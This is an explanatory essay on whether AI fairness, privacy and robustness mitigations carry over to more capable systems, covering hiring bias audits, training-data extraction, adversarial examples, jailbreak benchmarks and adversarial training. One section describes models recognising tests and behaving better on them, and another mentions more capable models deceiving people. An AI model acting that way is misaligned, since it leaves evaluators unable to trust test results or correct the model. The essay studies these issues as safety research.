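# Whether today's AI fairness, privacy and robustness mitigations carry over to more capable systems

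## The three kinds of failure and what it means for a fix to carry over

AI systems can treat groups of people unequally, disclose private information from their training data, and make gross errors when their inputs change slightly. Researchers study these as failures of fairness, privacy and robustness. They have developed many mitigations, which are changes to a system's data, training, model or surroundings meant to reduce one specific failure. Most of these mitigations date from when a model did one job, such as naming the object in a photograph. Systems in use in 2026 write software, answer questions on almost any subject and operate other programs. It is an open question how many of the older mitigations still work on such systems. Funding for research on today's failures is better spent if the results still hold for later systems.

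### One case of each failure

In 2014 Amazon set up a team to build software that would score job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported from five people familiar with the project that the system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and the graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms. According to the same people, the edit was no guarantee against other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates, and one of them said that the models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. (It said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.)

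Language models can now do the same screening. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name and asked whether to offer a phone interview, yes or no. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes to distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to distinctively Black ones. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured the White names, and seven significantly favoured the Black names even after a correction for multiple tests.

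The privacy case concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated large amounts of text from it and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorized. More than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. One gave a real person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These details were already online as contact information for a software project, but the model reproduced them outside that context, which Carlini and colleagues also count as a privacy violation.

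The standard example of a robustness failure is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that they could change an image network's answer by adding a pattern too faint to see, about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The network's answer was "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3% after it, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. They have since proposed many defences, but in 2026 they were still working out why image networks are vulnerable (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026).

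### How a model learns, and how people test it

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures the error with a cost function, and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the cost. It repeats this a great many times. For an image network, each example is a picture with the correct label attached. A language model needs no labels, because the text supplies them: the model has to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The cost that Carlini and colleagues describe amounts to one penalty per token, added up over the text:

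$$\text{cost}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p_t(\theta)$$

where $p_t(\theta)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$, given the tokens so far, assigns to the one that really came at position $t$. The higher those probabilities, the lower the cost.

All three failures can arise while this procedure works exactly as designed. If past applicants were mostly men, signs of being a man may help a model match the past. On the language-modelling objective, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the "optimal" solution is to memorise what follows every passage in the training set. The panda attack even borrows the machinery of training. Training works out how the cost $J$ changes when the parameters change; the attacker works out how it changes when the pixels $x$ change, and then moves every pixel a tiny step $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

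$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\eta$ is the pattern to add. There is usually no faulty line of code to delete, so mitigations have to change the data, the training or the system around the model.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A good score is evidence of how a model handles inputs that resemble the test, but it can be badly misleading about other inputs. The digit-reading networks in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments got about 1% of ordinary test images wrong and 89.4% of adversarial ones. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, can cause a similar drop without an attacker.

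General progress doesn't reliably close such gaps. Hendrycks, in a post from a series called Pragmatic AI Safety, warns that higher accuracy on familiar data does not necessarily bring high robustness. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* gives an example that cuts both ways: more capable language models avoid harmful answers better, and may also become more proficient at deceiving people. (Capability correlation, the rank correlation across models between a safety score and a general capability score, is one way to check which safety scores simply rise with capability.)

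The kind of system also matters. A single-task classifier maps an input to one label from a fixed list, so a tester can count its errors, both overall and for each group of people. A general-purpose model can do many tasks in many contexts, and most of its output is free text with no single correct label. An agent is a general-purpose model running in a loop with tools. The model produces an instruction, software carries it out, and the result comes back as new input. Errors can compound over many steps, and some have real-world effects before anyone checks for them.

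### Four things that could carry over

A mitigation transfers if it keeps reducing the failure it targets on a more capable system or in a new setting. This definition is ambiguous about what has to transfer.

The more capable system could be the patched model itself, put to new uses or built into a larger product. Amazon's edit was a fragile patch because it dealt with particular words, and it had no obvious value for a model that had picked up different ones.

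A fix could also carry over as a method that a developer applies afresh to each new model. One such method is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their digit-reading network, its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Nobody would expect that network to protect a language model, but the method might help if a developer can find inputs that make the new model fail and can afford to train on them.

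A proved guarantee fails in a different way. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training process outputs, doesn't weaken as models grow or attackers become cleverer. But the theorem can fail to fit the situation, or developers can be unwilling to accept its drawbacks. Carlini and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on choosing the right unit as a "record", that it lengthens training and usually reduces accuracy, and that the developers of GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5 (the leading language models of 2020) didn't use it. Some guarantees also rest on assumptions that nobody can check. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss methods for distribution shift which assume that the inputs may change but the right answer to any given input does not, or in symbols $p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$, with $p_0$ for training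 and $p^*$ for use. They call this assumption very strong and untestable, and worry that it could lead to silent failures.

Finally, there is knowledge of how to measure the failure. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues is a good example because its design predates large language models. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively Black and White names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of the White names. Gao and colleagues kept the design but replaced the recruiter with a language model.

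The measurement carried over, although the bias it detected changed direction. A mitigation that added a fixed bonus for Black names would have narrowed the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo and widened it in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that already favoured those names by 3.01 points. However, the panel has only one model from 2023, so it is better evidence that later models differ from GPT-3.5-turbo than of a steady trend. The audit also allowed only a one-word answer, which in effect turns a general-purpose model back into a classifier. Bias is harder to measure in a long written assessment, or in an agent that searches for candidates by itself.

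Measurement can also stop working as systems improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, reports that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can pass a well-designed test and still fail in real use.

### Four senses of "more capable"

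Capability here means how well a system performs across many tasks, including long tasks done with tools. The term covers four separate changes, and a mitigation may keep working after one of them but not another.

Scale is the easiest to study: more parameters, more training data, more computing power. It has no uniform effect on the failures. Carlini and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-2 were more vulnerable to extraction than smaller ones, although all had the same training data. In the hiring audit the larger of Meta's two models, Llama-3.3-70B, had a racial gap indistinguishable from zero where the smaller one had the widest in the panel. (The two also came from different releases, so size may not be the reason. And the larger one still significantly favoured women.)

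Generality is the range of tasks that one system takes on. It makes mitigations designed for a particular task harder to rely on, because designers can't test every use if they can't list them all. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, drew a comparison with a bridge, which is safe if it does a few things, such as not falling over. Engineers can reduce these to well-understood properties like tensile strength, but nobody knows a similarly short list for a system that may be asked to do almost anything.

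A more autonomous system does more before a person checks its work. Amodei and colleagues contrast systems that only give recommendations to people, where the potential for harm is relatively limited, with systems that control machinery directly and can do damage that people are not in a position to correct. Amazon's recruiters saw the tool's rankings but never relied on them alone, according to Dastin's sources. Without that human check, the same biased score would lead directly to a rejection. A mitigation that lowers the error rate by a fixed fraction therefore leaves an agent less safe than an adviser if the agent acts more often and nobody reviews its actions.

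The last change happens outside the system, where attackers get better tools too. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' security analyses already indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. A defence can therefore weaken even if the model behind it doesn't change. Taylor and colleagues (2016) proposed a related standard for safety methods, under which any solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a system not knowing a discoverable fact or being unable to come up with some strategy. They meant the AI system itself, but the standard seems to apply equally well to a defence that works only until an attacker thinks of the right trick.

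### Where the question came from

People were already suggesting in 2015 that work on present systems could prepare for later ones. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt (2015) argued that AI deserves the engineering care that bridges get and, more tentatively, that it also needs precautions beyond that. He thought machine learning fell short even of the ordinary standard because its models were opaque, hard to split into separate parts, fragile and poorly understood. As an example of fragility, he cited a program for recognising names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked much the same.

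Steinhardt answered the objection that it was too early to worry about advanced AI by arguing that some of the risks were already understood well enough to work on, and that the work would often improve existing systems too. He suggested five directions, including making models' decisions transparent and learning human values from imperfect evidence. But in the same essay he gave reasons to doubt that ordinary fixes would be enough. Highly capable systems might gain abilities too quickly for trial and error, and they would act in much more open-ended settings than existing methods for specifying safety could handle.

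A year later Amodei and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned the general idea into five research problems about accidents. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, cover up a mess so as not to see it, or clean an office floor with the harsh chemicals that had worked in a factory. They wanted experiments on existing systems, and expected the results to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah described all five as long-term research questions. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei thought that the research most valuable for safety also had substantial value for solving current problems.

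Only one of the 2016 paper's five problems, distribution shift, belongs to the three families discussed here. The paper lists privacy, fairness and security (which covers deliberate attacks) separately as related problems, and mentions only an expected "fruitful intersection" with its own topics. It therefore does not make a case for fairness and privacy research as practice for later dangers. The stronger claim, that a method for debiasing a classifier or protecting a medical database will help to control much more capable systems, needs separate evidence.

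The experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed used simple control tasks, Atari games and speech recognisers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and agents that reliably completed some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They also described performance as "jagged", with leading systems still failing at some seemingly simple tasks. The 2025 edition of their report had covered bias and privacy, but the 2026 edition left both to other assessments so that it could concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability.

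## How transfer is measured

Researchers can check whether better models have fewer safety failures by giving many models both capability tests and safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for dozens of language models in *Safetywashing*, whose title is their word for passing off a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their study is good evidence on which problems shrank as the models of that period improved, but much weaker evidence on whether any given mitigation transfers.

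### From a table of scores to one correlation

The method starts with a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and tests of common sense. They rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores vary more.

They then reduced each row to a single capability score by giving every benchmark $j$ a weight $w_j$ and adding up:

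$$s_i = \sum_{j} B_{ij}\, w_j$$

The weights are the first principal component of the table. Among weights whose squares sum to 1, these spread the models' totals out the most. A benchmark that rises and falls with most of the others gets a large weight. For chat models, the resulting score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the table and ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The choice of weights probably matters little. In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post presenting the study, one of its authors suspected that a plain average would give very similar results.

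The capability correlation is the Spearman correlation between this score and a safety score, oriented so that higher means safer. Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models. With $n$ models and no ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Take five models with capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and safety ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the models are one place out and one is exactly in place, so the squared differences sum to 4, and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Ren and colleagues would write this as 80%. They treat anything below 40% as low, and give for comparison the average correlation between two of their capability benchmarks, which is 67.5%.

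The correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure the size of an improvement. If the safety scores of five models rose from 90.1 to 90.5 in perfect order of capability, the correlation would be 100% even though the scores barely differed. A reader of the post raised a similar point, and an author agreed that the spread of the safety scores also matters.

### What the correlations were for bias and robustness

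The main analysis covers 26 chat models with openly available weights. A separate analysis covers image networks and uses accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as the capability score. Several of the robustness tests below use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse.

| Test | What the model faces | Capability correlation |
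|---|---|---|
| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions about people, with the answer in the text | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Decisions such as loans, for people of different groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Paired sentences, one more stereotyped than the other | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Questions about people, with no answer in the text | −37.3% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
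| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and distractions | 65.5% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks with a computed string of tokens added | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| PGD | Photographs with small, computed changes to the pixels | −41.8% |

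The two halves of BBQ differ so much because they measure different things. The disambiguated questions mostly test reading comprehension, because the text contains the answer. In the ambiguous questions it doesn't, so a model that names someone is guessing, perhaps from a stereotype. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind and other developers still often report the disambiguated scores as a safety result.

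Similarly, the older robustness tests ANLI and AdvGLUE were designed for language models such as BERT, from 2018, and no longer seem suited to later models. AdvGLUE's correlation of 65.5% is close to the 61.7% for the same tasks without any attack.

With 26 models, a rank correlation has to be above about 39% or below about -39% to be significant at the usual 5% level. All three low figures for bias and two of the three jailbreak figures fall short of that. Eight of the 26 models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would. It's safer to conclude that these failures did not clearly shrink with capability than that they grew.

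The −37.3% figure for ambiguous BBQ is especially uncertain. Ren and colleagues report +0.29 in the NeurIPS proceedings version of the study, which uses 22 chat models and a slightly different set of capability benchmarks. The appendix of the other version also lists exactly −37.3% for an unrelated bias test, so the figure may be a copying error.

The main analysis doesn't cover privacy. The closest benchmark it includes is WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and on which models get a better safety score for knowing less. Its correlations lie between −81% and −88%. Developers use WMDP to test unlearning, but removing some of a model's knowledge of virology may not stop it from reproducing someone's address. The only evidence on privacy is more specific, such as Carlini and colleagues' finding that larger versions of GPT-2 leaked more of their training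 data.

### The "bitter lesson" argument

Ren and colleagues want researchers to use these correlations to choose which safety problems to work on. They draw on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that methods that exploit growing computing power keep overtaking methods tuned for a fixed amount of it. They argue that if a safety problem shrinks whenever developers train a larger model, work on it today will soon be redundant, so safety researchers should work on problems that scaling does not improve or makes worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* also gives a practical reason to hurry, which is that if AI systems come to automate AI research, only a small computing budget may be available for safety while that happens.

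By this standard, most bias tests and jailbreaks are worth working on. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, has a correlation of 81.2%, so it does not qualify.

The argument that scaling will solve a problem holds only if the trend continues and the test captures the problem. A developer who took disambiguated BBQ as the measure of bias would wrongly conclude that scaling was solving it. Even when a test is good and its scores correlate strongly with capability, the failure rate may fall steadily and still be too high for use in a hospital. Ren and colleagues accept this and say that further safety work is warranted in such cases.

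### A problem that persists and a fix that transfers

Even if scaling does not affect a problem and a fix for it works on small models, a capability correlation does not show whether the fix will work on large ones, because nobody applies or removes a fix to compute it.

An invented case makes the gap visible. A developer has a mitigation for some failure and tries it on a small and a large model:

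| | Failure rate without the fix | Failure rate with the fix | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Large model | 20% | 16% | 20% |

Failures become rarer with size whether or not the developer uses the fix, so on a larger set of models with this pattern the capability correlation would be high in both cases. But the fix removes half of the small model's failures and only a fifth of the large one's. It still transfers in the minimal sense that it reduces failures, though it lowers the large model's failure rate from 20% to 16%, rather than to the 10% a developer might expect from the small model's result.

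A problem may also persist at every level of capability while the fix works equally well throughout. Ren and colleagues report an example in an appendix, from calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. More capable chat models were no better calibrated, but temperature tuning, which rescales a model's confidence, cut the average error from 39% to 18% and helped all models roughly equally. The low correlation between capability and calibration shows that scaling didn't solve the problem, but it would be a poor reason to give up on the fix.

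The −41.8% for pixel attacks is harder to interpret because the 63 networks behind it differed widely in how much mitigation they had already received. Most belong to four network designs, each adversarially trained at many strengths. Stronger adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the negative correlation may largely reflect differences in training strength. When Ren and colleagues looked only at networks trained against pixel changes of up to 4 or 8 steps out of 255, they found a strong positive relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Networks without adversarial training all did badly under attack. So among networks trained at similar strengths, the more accurate ones seem to have benefited more from adversarial training, even though the overall correlation is negative.

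### Testing the fix itself

A better test applies the same mitigation to models of several sizes from one family and compares each with an untreated control. The control should have the same starting model, data and further training, with only the mitigation left out. If $f_0(s)$ is the failure rate of the control at size $s$ and $f_1(s)$ that of the treated model, the share of failures removed is

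$$R(s) = 1 - \frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}$$

The mitigation keeps its effect if $R(s)$ stays level as $s$ grows. In the invented example, $R(s)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Researchers should also report both failure rates, since halving an already very low failure rate may not matter much. They need to test at least three model sizes to distinguish a trend from a single unusual model.

As models improve and fail less often, tests need more prompts to show whether a fix still has an effect. With 500 test prompts for each version of each model, the small model's drop from 40% to 20% is about seven standard errors, which is too large to be chance. The large model's drop from 20% to 16% is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance.

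Researchers have to decide what counts as the same mitigation at different model sizes. A setting that suits a small model may be wrong for a large one, so a fair test would allow the same tuning effort at each size. When the failure comes from an attacker, the result also depends on how much effort the attacker is allowed, which is why robustness researchers plot attack and defence together against computing power.

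The main obstacle is the lack of a control, because developers rarely release a second copy of a large model with one mitigation left out. The closest substitute in Ren and colleagues' data is to compare chat models with base models, which have had only the main training run. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −79.2% with capability among base models and −31.4% among chat models. The chat models' additional training may have weakened the link between capability and ease of misuse. But that training changes much more than refusals, and some weak base models may have passed as safe only because they couldn't write a usable harmful answer.

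Ren and colleagues recommend developing safety methods that raise the capability correlation, so that later models become safer as they improve. A method can meet this sensible goal without transferring to more capable models. In the invented case, the treated models get safer with size, which would satisfy the recommendation, even though the mitigation's effect shrinks.

Model size is also only one kind of capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed (143) use isolated, single-turn exchanges. A mitigation that works across model sizes on such tests could still fail in an agent that takes fifty steps with tools.

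### Newer models and different sets of models

All the language models in the study date from mid-2024 or earlier, and the main analysis excludes closed models for technical reasons. GPT-4o ranked clearly above every open model when placed on the same capability scale. Since then, developers have introduced agents, as well as reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the earlier work in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, including some reasoning models. Their capability score, which combined two tests of knowledge and reasoning, had a correlation of +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. When they expanded the set to 41 models, the correlation was +0.34, with an uncertainty range from +0.03 to +0.60, though the change could be due to chance. These results fit the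 earlier finding that capability alone does little against jailbreaks, and give at most a weak hint that the relation is turning positive. They did not repeat the bias tests.

Other recent work covers different failures but mostly points the same way:

- *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports, for 27 models, a correlation of −59.9% between training compute and honesty under pressure, and of +87.3% between compute and factual accuracy.
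- In *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of agents' tendency towards unsafe choices, the correlation between safety and a popular capability rating was only about 0.10.
- Reasoning models averaged 11.6% on a manipulation test in *DeepSight* (2026), where higher is safer, against about 30% for other models. On another of its tests, however, all three reasoning models scored above 94%.
- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) compares models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

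Correlations of this kind depend heavily on which models are in the set. One test used by Wang and colleagues measures how often a model correctly labels a harmless record of an agent's actions as harmless. Its correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.85 across their first nine models and 0.16 across twenty. Two safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, suggesting a trade-off, but +0.02 across eighteen. When they drew random sets of seven from those eighteen, a quarter of the sets produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

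A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually received more safety work, so a positive correlation could reflect that work rather than capability. The reader also noted that the choice of which models to include could raise or lower a correlation. An author agreed that the correlations are not causal and said they make most sense within a single family or among models trained in the same way. Wang and colleagues' correlations within single developers vary in sign and average −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and +0.26 for jailbreaks, so there is little evidence of a strong link there either.

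The post does not claim that its correlations will last. It notes that TruthfulQA was less correlated with scale when models were weaker, and says the same change is likely for sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinions back (a correlation of −66.8% among chat models). It describes the correlations as a starting point for working out which problems will remain. That seems about right, but it also means that a 2024 figure is a poor basis for a decision about 2026 models unless someone has measured it again.

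Some tests can no longer provide a useful measure of transfer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of sixty widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together. When Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with a single well-known jailbreak, half refused every request. A rank correlation can't order models that tie for the top score. A controlled test doesn't work either if the unmitigated model never fails, because the mitigation then has no failures to remove. Wang and colleagues recovered the differences between models by averaging over three jailbreaks, but harder tests of this kind will presumably saturate too.

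### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead when the model recognises it. Suppose a small and a large model both fail in 20% of real cases, but the large one recognises half of the test prompts and behaves perfectly on those. The measured failure rate would be 20% for the small model and 10% for the large one, so the problem would wrongly appear to halve with scale.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists terms typical of evaluations, tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal exchanges among the cues that a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random test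 prompt above a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. A model whose internal activity differs between the two need not behave differently, and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found that the internal signal was consistently stronger than anything visible in behaviour. Even so, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test.

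Whether models get better at recognizing tests as they grow matters a lot for measuring transfer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they do, along a smooth power law across four model families. Manek disputes this after testing 11 models with more sizes per family. Within a family, recognition sometimes rose and then fell, or fell as the models grew. The cues may also change with size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which covers models below 14 billion parameters, reports that smaller models rely mostly on a prompt's format, while larger ones start to use its content. If so, a tester who only cleans up the format will hide the test from small models better than from large ones, which will make scaling look more helpful than it is.

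An untreated control removes this error only if both copies of the model recognise the tests equally often. They may not, since a mitigation that trains a model on prompts resembling the test could teach it to behave well specifically on those prompts. Testers can reduce the risk by using realistic material or by interfering with the model's ability to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* combined edited prompts with direct changes to the internal activity of small models, which changed their behaviour in about 71% of cases on 200 prompts that they readily recognised as tests.

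## Robustness: training models to withstand bad inputs

In a nearly controlled test of whether adversarial training carries over to larger models, researchers gave the same training to language models of very different sizes and then attacked each one. The method worked at every size they tried, but it mostly protected models against attacks similar to the ones used in training. General skill doesn't provide the missing protection, since Go programs far stronger than any human still lose to opponents that amateurs can beat.

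### Photographs from a different source

Distribution shift can lower a network's accuracy even when the new photographs show the same kinds of object as the old ones. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. The networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed.

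Accuracy on many other collections has also risen with ordinary accuracy, which is why ImageNet-A had such a high capability correlation (97.9%). They probably rise together because the old and new tests require mostly the same skills. A network that tells a fox from a dog by the shape of the animal's head, rather than by the snow behind it, will do better on both. But gains on the original test don't guarantee gains on the new ones, because a network can also improve on the original by learning quirks of its photographs.

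The pattern makes mitigations hard to judge, since anything that improves a network in general will also raise its accuracy on shifted photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

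Here $\beta$ is the shifted-photograph accuracy expected of a network with standard training, given its accuracy on the originals. Suppose that standard networks with 75% on the originals get 62% on the shifted set, and those with 80% get 68%. A mitigation that moves a network from 75% and 62% to 80% and 68% has an effective robustness of zero, because a standard network with 80% on the originals would also get 68% on the shifted set. A mitigation that leaves the original accuracy at 75% but raises the shifted accuracy to 68% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

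Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks and found that the specialised robustness training of the time seldom made them perform better on natural shifts in the data than their ordinary accuracy predicted. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but its benefits were modest. Performance on artificial blur or noise was a poor guide to performance on natural shifts.

A much larger gain came in 2021 from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with an older network that matched its 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects, CLIP got 88.9% right and the older network 37.7%. Fitting CLIP more closely to ImageNet raised its accuracy there by about 9 points but slightly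 lowered its average accuracy on test sets whose images differ from ImageNet's. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) traced CLIP's advantage mainly to the variety of its training images.

So the biggest improvement came from broader pretraining (the main training run) rather than from a mitigation designed for distribution shift. However, drawings are probably familiar to a model that has seen a large part of the web. Broad pretraining may have reduced the number of unfamiliar inputs without making models much better at handling those that remain, such as scans from a hospital machine with unusual settings.

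*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 vision models on images with changed colours, overlaid patterns, blur, noise and different artistic styles. It measured how often these changes made a model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. This failure rate was 3.2 percentage points lower on average with ten times as many training images, and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. Larger models are usually trained on more data, so each figure partly reflects the other factor. When both factors were fitted together, the failure rate was 0.5 points lower with ten times as much data and 12.5 points lower with ten times as many parameters.

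The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so the fit is not a controlled comparison. A large model trained on 142 million carefully selected images had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but didn't beat it. All the models did worse than people. Under the heaviest overlay, even the best models misidentified about 13% of the images that human volunteers recognised.

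These image changes were the same for every model and were not found by searching for one model's weak points. Scale also gives some protection against such searches. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, earlier work on small images found that robustness improved with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90% accuracy, partly because some altered images fooled people too.

### Adversarial training as a contest

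Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average cost on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low cost on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} J(\theta, x', y_i)$$

The set $A(x_i)$ contains every changed version of example $x_i$ that the attacker may use. For a photograph, it might contain every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 8 steps out of 255. For an email, it might contain every version with ten extra tokens at the end. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the version with the highest loss under the current parameters. The outer minimum represents the developer, who chooses parameters that keep the loss low even on that version.

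Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network, because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, there are about $10^{47}$ ordered sequences of ten tokens. Developers instead run a practical attack and train on whatever it finds. The trained model can still fail if a better search finds a worse input in $A(x_i)$, or if a real attacker uses an input outside $A(x_i)$.

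Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned this contest into a loop for language models:

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the model as it currently stands, and add the results to a growing pool.
2. Put together 1,000 examples, up to 80% of them from the pool and the rest unaltered. Recent attacks and those with a high cost are more likely to be picked from the pool.
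3. Train the model on these examples, save a copy for testing, and begin again with a slightly stronger attack.

The attack has to get stronger because a model that has been through several rounds resists the original attack almost completely. The unaltered examples keep the model good at its normal task, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed level or improved.

### The same training at different model sizes

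Howe and colleagues applied this loop to Pythia, a family of language models built for research, at sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and to the more modern Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 7 billion. They replaced each model's text output with a choice between two labels and trained it for tasks such as spotting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. Even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly, so the researchers could compare models across three orders of magnitude in size on a task they could all do. They measured the attack success rate only on examples that a model had classified correctly before the attack.

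Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no visible difference. Size made less difference to Qwen2.5 models than to Pythia models, and seemed to help Qwen2.5 models on only some tasks.

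Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The training also took little computing power compared with pretraining. On the spam task, using 0.001% as much computing power as pretraining cut the success rate of an attack of fixed strength against Pythia models from 50% to less than 10%.

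Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power, because each round uses more of it. Part of their advantage came from starting out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes improved at similar rates from their starting points, so larger models kept any lead they had but didn't extend it. This is close to the level $R(s)$ of a mitigation that keeps its effect as models grow.

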